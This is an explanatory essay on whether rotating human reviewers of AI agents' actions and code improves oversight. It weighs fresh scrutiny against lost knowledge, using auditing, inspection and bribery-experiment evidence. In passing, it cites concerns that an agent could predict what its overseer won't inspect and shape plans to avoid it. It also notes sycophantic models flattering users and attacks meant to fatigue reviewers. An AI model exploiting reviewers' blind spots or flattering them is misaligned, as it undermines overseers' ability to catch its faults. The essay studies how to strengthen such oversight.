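# Rotating inexperienced reviewers onto AI approvals: the cost in oversight quality

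## What does it mean to rotate reviewers onto AI approvals, and why do it?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, without a person directing each one. Organisations that use agents, or that use AI to recommend decisions, often give someone an approval duty, the job of deciding whether an AI system's proposed action or finished work may go ahead. Rotation means replacing the people who hold this duty on a schedule, regardless of how well they have done it. A term is the time one reviewer serves before being replaced.

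United States law already requires public companies' audits to rotate the partner who leads them, and several writers now want a similar rule for the people who approve what AI systems do. They hope that a newcomer will look harder and refuse more readily than someone who has been clicking "approve" for a year, but the newcomer will also know less. Almost nobody has measured whether the added scrutiny makes up for the lost knowledge when people review AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from related fields, especially auditing.

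### What an approver does

The smallest approval duty is the permission prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to stop by default and ask for the user's consent before running a command or changing a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Each decision covers a single step and takes seconds. The person approving is usually also the person who wants the task finished, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count this double role among the main obstacles to good oversight. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. In August 2026 Anthropic switched the default on several plans to an automatic mode, in which a classifier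 vets the agent's actions instead. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the classifier has blocked an action three times in a row, so people now review fewer and stranger cases.

Code review is a slower duty. An agent submits finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. A human reviewer reads the change, may comment on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as the main human check between an agent's output and running software. A small share of reviewers tends to do most of this work. In the paper's data on open-source projects, 2,494 people wrote 16,895 reviews of agent-written code, and 400 of them (about 16%) wrote roughly two thirds of the reviews.

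The highest-stakes approvals are sign-offs on recommendations that could change someone's life. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) considers judges who use AI decision-support systems in court and may also have to oversee them under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires organisations deploying high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposes demanding sign-off for any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. The approver would have to understand the action's rationale, costs and benefits, and the AI might have to teach them the background and quiz them before the approval counted.

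How much knowledge a newcomer lacks depends on the duty. An experienced programmer can judge many permission prompts on the first day, because a command that deletes a directory does much the same thing everywhere. A code reviewer needs to know why the project handles errors in an unusual way. Schulman's approver would need a lot of background for every decision, no matter who held the post.

### Why replace someone who has done nothing wrong?

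The most common reason for rotating reviewers is habituation, the decline in scrutiny that follows many uneventful approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how review gradually becomes a reflex after repeated approval requests, and how reviewers who over-trust the machine stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of code reviewers, traces it to Mackworth's experiments, in which people grew worse at spotting rare signals over time, and to the "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose as reviewers gained experience with agents, though improvements in the code could explain part of the rise.

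Habituation in this sense differs from tiredness and needs a different remedy. A reviewer who stops reading late in the afternoon needs a break. Replacing the reviewer makes sense only when the decline builds up over weeks and persists after a good night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues accordingly list enforced breaks separately from rotation.

A second worry is that reviewers may become attached to the AI or be slowly persuaded by it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* cites Jakesch and colleagues, who found that extended interaction with opinionated language models shifted users' judgement. Mitchell and colleagues add research showing that sycophantic models endorse what users think and do more often than human judges would, and that users prefer these models and trust them more. They also raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could choose plans or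 explanations the overseer won't see. A new reviewer with different habits would make such predictions less accurate, at least until the agent had learned those habits. However, most of this evidence comes from people talking with chatbots. Someone who reads code changes and never chats with the agent is less exposed to its agreeable manner, so the argument applies best when the approver questions the AI and reads its replies.

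Rotation is also meant to prevent capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests or adopt the viewpoint of whoever is being reviewed. Capture can happen without bribery. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on research into "cognitive capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's way of thinking without noticing. The best numbers come from outside AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. In AI approvals, the influence would usually come from people too, either the team that runs the agent and wants its work shipped or the vendor that sold the agent.

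Rotation addresses the habits, friendships and shared assumptions that a reviewer develops over time, but it does little about pressures that come with the job. If a manager counts approvals per hour, the replacement faces the same target. For that problem, Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the approver's role and dropping productivity targets that put careful readers at a disadvantage.

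### Who proposes it, and in what form

The proposals differ in what they would rotate and how fast. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to move people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and to divide long-running or high-stakes oversight into shifts. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and responding to a miss by giving the reviewer a break, retraining them or moving them. Such a move depends on performance, so it isn't rotation in the strict sense. They ask deployers to assign oversight only to people with the expertise to evaluate the output, which limits who can rotate in.

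Yu and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's share of the agent's pull requests rather than limiting how long a reviewer serves, though they do not say what share is excessive. A cap could leave experienced reviewers in place and spread the work among them, which would lose far less knowledge than sending them away.

The most drastic scheme, proposed in a post on an online discussion forum, would replace all operators, review teams and auditors every two to three months so that nobody grows used to inspection. Sessions with the AI would last no more than 30 minutes, with a limit of two hours a day, and operators would work in pairs and record their findings separately. The rotation is this fast because the scheme is meant for a future AI able to manipulate the people around it, but the post gives no evidence about how long manipulation takes or how long an auditor needs to learn the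 job. A published handbook on AI governance recommends rotating staff who watch dashboards and sort alerts every six to twelve months, with a planned handover and a written checklist. A legal proposal that draws on democratic theory would rotate the outside auditors of AI systems, who might otherwise go easy on a client to be hired again. It acknowledges that rotation may make auditors less competent and suggests a minimum standard to compensate.

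Idowu and colleagues consider rotation as a way to stop AI agents from colluding with one another. They draw on methods that people use against price-fixing and corruption, including mandatory staff rotation, which keeps overseers from becoming too familiar with the firms they supervise. For AI, though, they propose rotating mostly software: the agents' model versions, their interaction partners, and the oversight agents or configurations that monitor them. Replacing one oversight model with another need not lose any knowledge, since the second may be just as capable. Their argument therefore gives a reason to rotate human approvers but doesn't account for the main drawback, which is the loss of knowledge.

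Raji and colleagues are more cautious, calling the evidence on compulsory auditor rotation mixed. They suggest that a future oversight board for AI audits could decide whether to require it. Of the 13 audit schemes they compare, from children's products to nursing homes, only two require rotation: the audit of company accounts and the verification of greenhouse gas emissions in California. They also describe a "bias-expertise tradeoff", in which the longer auditors know a client, the better they understand it and the harder they may find it to be strict.

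None of these proposals includes a trial comparing human approvers who rotated with those who stayed. They rely on analogy, or on signs that scrutiny declines when people stay in the role for a long time. These signs only partly support rotation, because they don't show what a replacement would have caught.

### Competence times independence

A definition from auditing covers both sides of the trade. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) describes this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. Discovery is usually taken to depend on the auditor's competence, and reporting on the auditor's independence, according to *A Review of the Concept and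 Measures of Audit Quality* (Montenegro and Brás, 2018). Investors receive the same clean report whether the auditor misses a fraud or finds it and keeps quiet.

The definition needs some adjustment for AI approvals. The market's assessment can go, since what matters is how often the reviewer really does stop a fault. Competence becomes the chance that a reviewer who examines a faulty item recognises the fault. Independence becomes the chance that a reviewer examines an item properly and refuses it when a fault is found, despite habit, loyalty or pressure. The catch rate, meaning the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer stops, is then:

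catch rate = competence × independence

To catch a fault, the reviewer must examine the item (with probability *e*), recognise the fault once they have examined it (*c*), and refuse the item once they have recognised the fault (*r*). The catch rate is *e* × *c* × *r*, where *c* is competence and *e* × *r* is independence. This definition of independence is broader than DeAngelo's because it includes examining the item, and a habituated approver fails at that step, before finding anything to report.

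Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long-serving reviewer has a competence of 0.80 but has grown slack, with an independence of 0.60. Their catch rate is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48 of every 100 faulty items. A replacement has an independence of 0.90 but recognises only half the faults, a competence of 0.50, so their catch rate is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The organisation now catches slightly fewer faults, even though independence has risen by half. To match the long-serving reviewer, the replacement would need a competence of 0.48 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.53.

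In general, rotation is worthwhile only if the newcomer's competence, as a fraction of the old reviewer's, is greater than the old reviewer's independence divided by the newcomer's. In the example, that threshold is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or two thirds. If the old reviewer were still alert, with an independence of 0.85, the newcomer would need about 94% of the old reviewer's competence. So the case for rotation depends heavily on how much independence the present reviewers have lost, which many organisations will not know.

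The formula doesn't count good work that a reviewer wrongly refuses, so a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate while bringing the work to a halt. It also treats a newcomer's competence as fixed, when it should rise during the term, and how fast it rises determines how long a term should be. Knowledge and independence may also be linked, since a newcomer who lacks knowledge may distrust their own judgement and give way to a confident AI or an impatient colleague.

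### Kinds of newcomer

How much competence a team loses when it replaces a reviewer depends on what the new reviewer doesn't know. A domain novice, such as a lawyer asked to approve database changes, lacks knowledge of the subject matter. A system novice knows the subject but is new to this AI system, codebase or client, as a senior engineer would be after transferring from another team. Even a skilled outsider has to learn the system. Raji and colleagues note that it could take an auditor significant time to understand how data about housing advertisements flows through a large platform.

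Being new to working with AI is a separate kind of inexperience. Someone may have maintained a codebase for ten years without ever supervising an agent. That person knows what correct code looks like but may not know that an agent can misreport its own actions, or that fluent prose is a poor sign of accuracy. Training can address some of this, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers which errors to expect. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests, so practice alone is no guarantee of good oversight.

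Rotation always produces system novices, because its purpose is to bring in someone who has not been working with the system. Even a reviewer who returns after a year away will find that others have changed the code and that a different model may be writing it. Rotation produces domain novices only when the pool of replacements includes unqualified people, which an organisation can prevent by setting a standard for entry.

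Short terms make that standard harder to keep. With terms of two to three months, and nobody returning within the year, each post needs four to six people annually, so ten posts need 40 to 60 qualified reviewers. A large software company might find that many, but a hospital that needs specialists in one branch of medicine probably could not, and would have to lengthen the terms, bring people back sooner or lower the standard. The supply may also shrink over time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI agent available may never acquire the skills needed to check its work.

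## Do fresh reviewers catch what long-serving ones let through?

The most direct test would give the same faulty items to a new reviewer and a long-serving one, and count how many each stopped. Researchers studying AI approvals have instead mostly tracked how the same people change as they handle more approvals. Studies of inspectors come closer to that test, because a new inspector often visits a site that a colleague has already passed.

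### How reviewers of AI-written code change

Yu and colleagues studied people who review the work of coding agents in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included the 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. Together, these people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Each review ended in an approval, a request for changes, or comments without a verdict. To track experience, they divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

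| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews ending in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews ending in a request for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The gap in approvals is smaller if one compares the first half of each person's reviews (30.1% approved) with the second half (36.8%), which averages out the extremes. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

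The paper leans towards habituation mainly because line comments fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly changed commented as much as before. The paper argues that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agent would approve more often but read just as closely. That is reasonable, but a comment usually marks a problem, so cleaner code would lead to fewer comments and more approvals even from a reviewer who read every line.

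It is a serious possibility that the agents were writing cleaner code. The agents the authors focused on all received updates during 2025, and the authors had no direct measure of code quality. They compared the agents' pull requests with human ones in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of the humans'. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, while the approval rate for the agents' work was about ten points higher. This rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but it doesn't show whether they got used to the agents or the agents improved, since either could have raised the agents' approval rate relative to the humans'.

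In a more direct check, the authors fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the number of reviews the person had done and from the date. The number of reviews accounted for nearly all the predictive power, whereas the date should have mattered if agents were steadily improving. But each person's review count rises with the date, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects well. People may also learn to get better work out of an agent, for instance by describing tasks more clearly, and that improvement would depend on experience rather than the date.

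The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue got longer and not because reviewers read more slowly. If overload explains the extra approvals, the project needs more reviewers, since a replacement who inherits the same queue will soon be approving at the same rate.

Even if habituation explains the whole change, the study overstates the benefit of rotation. The reviewers in the earliest tenth were new to judging agents' work, but many presumably knew their projects well. Rotation would often bring in reviewers who don't know the project. Requests for changes are also only a rough measure of faults caught, because some concern style and some are mistaken.

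Experience can change how people supervise as well as how much. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses Anthropic's figures on Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had stopped checking each step and instead stepped in when something went wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the increase in interruptions. Knowing when to interrupt is probably a skill, though, and counting only approvals would make these users look as if they had grown careless.

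### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

A seeded fault, a known error placed in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it, avoids the uncertainty about quality. Anthropic ran such a test in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers, whom it describes as developers. They did coding work in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company running the trial replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

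Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The 17% is roughly what a fresh system novice achieved in that setting. Even a policy that kept everyone as alert as they were at the start would have let through five out of six dangerous commands. Real users might do better, because they are protecting their own files and would notice a command that doesn't belong there. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and may not have recognized an odd command in an unfamiliar system.

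The drop from 17% to 5% happened within a single session. Nobody forgets in an hour that deleting a database is dangerous, so competence presumably held steady while independence fell by about 70%. By the break-even rule, a fresh replacement with only 30% of the first reviewer's competence would then catch as much. A lunch break might have reversed the drop, but rotating reviewers every few months would not prevent it, because the replacement would reach the fiftieth prompt on the first morning.

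Part of the drop may be a selection effect rather than a real decline, meaning that the testers being compared already differed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was random. If it wasn't, the fastest clickers may have been overrepresented among those who got past 50, and they may have been careless from the start.

Whether a break is enough depends on how long habituation lasts. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell over the week and only partly recovered between days. Some habituation therefore seems to outlast a night's sleep, and a change of reviewer could address it.

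Changing the warning could also address it. Vance and colleagues favour the explanation that the brain compares a repeated sight with a stored model of it and responds less when the two match. They therefore tried warnings whose appearance kept changing, with a new symbol, a red background or a small movement. Attention to these fell much less. In a second experiment, which kept the same users for all three weeks, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Those who saw the standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those who saw the changing ones still heeded them at a high rate at the end.

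The type of request also matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, people who routinely approve single commands are evidently still able to reject a plan.

Practitioners' accounts suggest that several causes are at work together. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Replacing reviewers every few months would do little to stop an attacker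 who can send one reviewer a hundred harmless requests in an afternoon.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) examined restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. A replacement might find more simply by being stricter, so Jin and Lee adjusted for each inspector's usual standards. They attribute the remaining difference to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit than on later ones. Tiredness within a session can't explain why inspectors report less when they return, because their visits to a site are usually weeks or months apart.

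The newcomers in Florida had not inspected the restaurant before, but they had inspected others and knew the hygiene rules. A refrigerator that is too warm is a violation in every kitchen. The result therefore applies best to approvals that need little local knowledge, such as permission prompts. It applies less well to code review, where a strange-looking line may be there for a good reason that only the regular reviewers know.

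Factory audits allow a direct comparison between freshness and experience. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Raji and colleagues drew on this supplier-audit research when they described inspectors going easy on familiar sites. The auditors checked working conditions against a list of yes-or-no items, such as locked exits, child labour and pay below the minimum wage.

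Factories fix problems between audits, so a returning auditor would find fewer violations even if they were just as rigorous as before. Better AI code creates the same difficulty for Yu and colleagues. Short and colleagues could deal with it more directly, by comparing each factory with itself and allowing for whether the audit was its second, third or fourth. After these adjustments, teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

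Experience and training had effects at least as large as that of freshness. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken, so a fresh team whose best-trained member had taken two fewer courses would lose nearly all the gain from being fresh. Teams also reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the auditing company, with the number rising steeply at first and then more slowly. On the published coefficients, if a new team's longest-serving member had four years at the company instead of the old team's five, the difference would cancel most of the gain from freshness. If that member had only one year, the lost experience would reduce reported violations by about 17%, four times what freshness adds.

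That comparison is the closest thing available to a measure of how independence trades off against competence, and it is unfavourable to inexperienced replacements. The auditors' assignments depended mostly on language and availability, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but nobody assigned training at random. Years of service measure general auditing experience, so the figures show the effect of bringing in someone newer to the profession. The 4% already reflects new auditors' unfamiliarity with the particular factory, because returning auditors knew it and still reported less. Local knowledge probably doesn't help much with a fixed checklist, but it would help more in a large codebase, where the advantage of a fresh reviewer might shrink or disappear.

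Audit teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer. This effect was twice as large as the effect of having auditors who had been to the factory before. Replacing the auditor does not change the incentive created by who pays.

A count of violations is also a flawed measure of quality, because fussiness raises it. Short and colleagues cite earlier research by Bardach and Kagan in which new government inspectors reported every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones were dangerous. A new reviewer of AI work might likewise refuse many harmless changes and still miss a harmful one.

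Product recalls are a better measure, since they record what went wrong afterwards. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied seven years of medical device factory inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The risk of a later recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. A bad result on the first visit reliably predicted recalls, but the link grew unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

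The 57% deserves less weight than the 21% because it rests on far fewer visits. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits in its appendix but only 171 third visits, and a plant that sees the same investigator three times in seven years may be unusual in other ways. The investigator's attention may also be only part of the explanation. Siemsen suggested that plant managers who become familiar with an investigator may let their own standards slip. In that case, some of the benefit of a new investigator comes before the visit, because managers who don't know what the next person will look for keep their standards up.

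INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the society that publishes the journal, describes two remedies that the researchers tested in their analysis. One was never to send an investigator to the same plant twice, and the other was never to send the same investigator twice in a row. Both removed the problem of familiarity. The researchers estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for an extra $800,000 in travel. These are projections from past records, not results of an FDA trial. The second remedy is more interesting for AI approvals because two experienced investigators can alternate indefinitely, so the plant need never see a beginner.

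### What happens when the pairs keep changing

Familiarity can also lead to corruption, which Abbink (1999) studied in a controlled experiment. *Staff Rotation* (published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*) tested a German government plan to rotate officials in posts exposed to bribery. Students at the University of Bonn played a game for money over 30 rounds, half of them as firms and half as officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

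In each round a firm could offer its official a bribe of up to nine units of the game's currency, and the official received triple any amount they accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 units, and another that gave the firm 56 and the official 30, before counting the bribe, and took three units from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned.

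Abbink paired each firm with a different official in every round, whereas an earlier experiment with the same rules had kept the pairs together throughout. The average bribe offer fell by 44%, from 2.93 units to 1.65, and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds, down from 43.3%. Officials turned down bribes about as often as before, but they were less likely to do the firm a favour in return. Because the pairs kept changing, neither side could count on the other to reward it in the next round.

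Later experiments broadly agree that rotation makes officials less corrupt, but they agree less about its effect on firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, looked at officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners, and the German firms also offered bribes less often.

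In AI approvals, the more likely exchange is a favour between colleagues, in which a reviewer lets a team's agent ship its work and expects the same courtesy later. The game's logic still applies to such favours, but the effect may not be the same size. The game also didn't test competence. Every official could see which option did the damage, so the experiment measured only their willingness to refuse. Abbink notes that the data don't measure the training that rotation requires or the familiarity with the work that reviewers lose.

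### Which of these benefits needs a newcomer?

A new reviewer may do better than the one they replaced because they pay closer attention, have no existing relationship with the party under review, or are simply a second person checking work that someone else has already passed. People who favour changing financial auditors tend to call all of these a "fresh look". Separating these causes matters because an organisation can often get the benefit without using an inexperienced reviewer.

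Rest restores some of a reviewer's attention without bringing in a new person, and so does a prompt that looks different or asks a more substantial question. If habituation persists after a night's sleep, the reviewer may need a longer period on other work, which is one purpose of the task rotation that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The reviewer can then return with their knowledge mostly intact. How long that period would have to be is unclear, because Vance and colleagues measured recovery overnight and not over weeks.

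A new reviewer can break up a relationship without being less experienced than the old one. Abbink's officials kept their jobs and their experience from one round to the next, and only the pairings changed. A software company could do something similar by assigning each of an agent's pull requests at random to one of five engineers who all know the codebase. No team could then cultivate a relationship with a particular reviewer, and nobody would have to learn the system from scratch. The arrangement gets harder when only one or two people are qualified, and it fails if all five report to the manager who wants the work shipped.

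The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the work is still there to inspect. A new inspector can find what the last one missed in a kitchen or a factory, but an agent's command runs once. If the old reviewer approved the deletion of a directory in March, the reviewer who takes over in April can't catch it. Code is an intermediate case, because a faulty change stays in the project, but a new reviewer mostly reads new changes and comes across old ones by accident.

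A risky action gets a real second look only if two people examine it before it goes ahead, and then it makes sense to keep the experienced reviewer as one of them. In the earlier invented example, the slack but knowledgeable reviewer catches 48% of faults and the alert but inexperienced one catches 45%. If both review every item and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss a fault 0.52 × 0.55 = 28.6% of the time, so together they catch about 71%. The true figure would be lower, since some faults are hard for everyone and each reviewer may relax knowing the other is there. The organisation would also be paying for two reviews instead of one.

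None of these substitutes works well when everybody who knows the system has come to share an assumption, such as that a certain kind of warning from the agent is always harmless. Resting, shuffling or pairing up these reviewers won't change the assumption, and only someone from outside the group is likely to question it. Short and colleagues made a similar prediction, that returning auditors would concentrate on the areas they had highlighted before, but their data couldn't distinguish a shared blind spot from a friendly relationship.

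## Do auditors make more errors in their first year with a client?

A newcomer may question what the regular reviewers take for granted, but has to learn a good deal before those questions are much use. Company audits give the best evidence of how much the quality of review suffers during that learning. In an audit, outside accountants check a company's published accounts for serious errors, and a first-year audit is an audit firm's first for a given client. The qualified accountants who lead these audits often have decades of experience. They are system novices, new to the client but not to the subject. A reviewer who also lacked the subject knowledge would probably do worse.

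Evidence suggests that new auditors do worse when they start late, especially at complicated clients, and perhaps when they work for smaller firms. It is much harder to show that first-year audits are worse in general, although the accounting profession has long argued that audits fail far more often in the early years.

### What a new auditor has to learn

Much of auditing is noticing what looks wrong, which requires knowing what normally happens. Someone who has audited a retailer for five years will wonder why unsold stock fell in a month when it always rises. A new auditor doesn't know the usual figures, where past mistakes were, or which of the company's computer systems produce unreliable numbers. Until they find out, they have to rely more on explanations from the managers whose accounts they are checking. An approver new to a codebase is in much the same position when the quickest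 way to understand a change is to ask the agent that wrote it.

GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), based on a survey for the US Congress, found that about 95% of the larger audit firms considered knowledge of the client's operations, systems and reporting practices of great or very great importance for spotting errors. About 79% of these firms and of the large companies surveyed thought that changing auditors raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. However, the firms stood to lose clients if Congress made rotation compulsory, and the companies expected to pay for it. The answers explain the concern about new auditors, but they don't measure errors.

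A 2017 rule in South Africa limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company. For *Costs and benefits of mandatory audit firm rotation* (2024), Harber, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun interviewed ten partners who had just led a first audit after a change of firm under the rule. They also interviewed nine chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee the auditor. One partner's firm won the job on 10 October for a financial year ending in March. The partner had no staff scheduled and no files from earlier years, and the company had to report its results in May.

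The partners made up for what they didn't know by putting in 20% to 100% more of their own time than on a repeat audit. At one large company, the lead partner hand-picked 25 other partners to audit the subsidiaries. Most of the committee chairs thought that losing the old auditor's knowledge had done less harm than they feared. At another company, the new auditor disputed how managers had classified cash flows from an acquisition, and the company corrected the previous year's accounts.

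Neither group had much reason to admit to a bad audit, and interviewees can't report errors that everyone missed. Still, extra effort plausibly replaces some of the missing knowledge. A code reviewer with time to spare can make that effort, but someone who answers permission prompts all day hardly can, because doubling the time spent on each prompt would stall the work.

The clients mostly refused to pay for the effort, and the partners estimated that their firms failed to recover 20% to 50% of the fee in the first year. Economists since DeAngelo in the early 1980s have pointed out that audit firms often bid below cost to win a client and earn the money back later. A firm that upsets its new client and loses the job after a year never earns that money back. Harber and colleagues warn that this may tempt new auditors to give way in disputes.

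So a newcomer can start out less independent than the person they replace, contrary to the usual argument for rotation. Whether this applies to AI approvals depends on the reviewer's contract. An outside company hoping for a renewal has the same incentive as a new audit firm, and an employee on probation has it to a lesser degree. A salaried engineer who takes over approvals for six months has no investment to recover.

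### One firm's grades for its own audits

Most studies of auditors infer audit quality from the client's accounts. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) instead uses internal reviews of the audits themselves, supplied by one of the four largest audit firms. The firm's reviewers had gone back over 265 American audits, including 120 first-year audits. They recorded deficiencies in 55 activities and graded each audit as a whole.

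The first-year audits got the lowest grades, even though the auditors had spent more hours on them than on later ones. *Impacts of Audit Firm Tenure and Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services*, the researchers' summary for the International Federation of Accountants, reports that quality at private companies rose quickly after the first year, then fell when the relationship grew very long, until it was no better than at the start. At public companies, quality rose slowly and never fell, but it was not reliably above the first-year level until the firm had served the client for more than 13 years.

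The results for private companies, but not public ones, fit the theory behind rotation, in which reviewers first learn and later become less careful. Bell and colleagues suggest that markets and regulators kept the public companies' auditors disciplined. If they are right, long terms do less harm when someone regularly checks the reviewers' work. An organisation that checks a sample of its approvers' past decisions might then have less need to replace them.

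The first-year result has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. They collected the data in 2003, just after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had been one of the five largest audit firms. Andersen had been the previous auditor in 80% of the 120 first-year audits. When the researchers left out the former Andersen clients, the remaining first-year audits were no worse than audits in later years.

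That leaves only about 24 first-year audits, too few to rule out a moderate deficit. But the study is no longer good evidence that first-year audits are worse in ordinary times. The Andersen cases may have been unusual, for example because some clients' accounts were in poor order or because the firm's internal reviewers judged the cases more strictly after the scandal.

The sudden rush of clients may also have overstretched the firm that took them on. Some schemes for rotating AI reviewers would strain teams in the same way. The online proposal to replace everyone every few months would leave a team with no experienced colleagues to ask, unless the changes were staggered.

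### Missed bankruptcies and fraud

Grades for process don't show whether an auditor missed anything important, so other researchers have looked at companies that later failed. In 2002 an Australian parliamentary committee asked the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu for research that one of its representatives had mentioned, on how ineffective the first two years of an audit were. The firm's reply, *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), enclosed a new study by Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan, *Auditor tenure and audit reporting failures*.

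An auditor who seriously doubts that a client will survive the coming year must add a warning to the audit report. Geiger and Raghunandan studied 117 American companies that were already in financial trouble before they went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. Auditors had included the warning in the reports for 59 of them and left it out for the other 58. The researchers adjusted for the company's size, how distressed it was, whether it had defaulted on its debts, and the time between the report and the bankruptcy.

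After these adjustments, auditors who had served the client longer were more likely to have given the warning. If length of service made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 3% of the time. Auditors with more than three years at the client did better than newer ones, but there was no further improvement after six years. Only 13 of the 117 cases were first-year audits, so the finding applies to the first few years together and is little evidence about the first year alone.

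Geiger and Raghunandan offer two explanations, which their data can't separate. New auditors may have been less independent because they feared losing a client before recovering their costs, or less competent because they didn't understand the business well enough to doubt the managers' rescue plans. Only the second explanation would apply to a salaried AI approver. The study also looked only at companies that went bankrupt, so it doesn't count needless warnings about companies that survived.

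A larger follow-up, *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients* (Read and Yezegel, 2016), narrows the finding. It examined 401 public companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2008. At smaller audit firms, auditors missed more bankruptcies in their early years with a client and then improved. At the four largest firms, time with the client made no detectable difference. Big firms may have specialists whom a newcomer can ask, or they may care less about losing one client. If the first explanation is right, the result is encouraging for a large software company but less so for a start-up where one engineer approves everything.

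Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts from 1990 to 2001 with companies that had not been cited, using both a matched group and the wider population. Fraud was also more likely in the first three years of an auditor's service, and they found no sign that it became more likely when the auditor stayed a long time.

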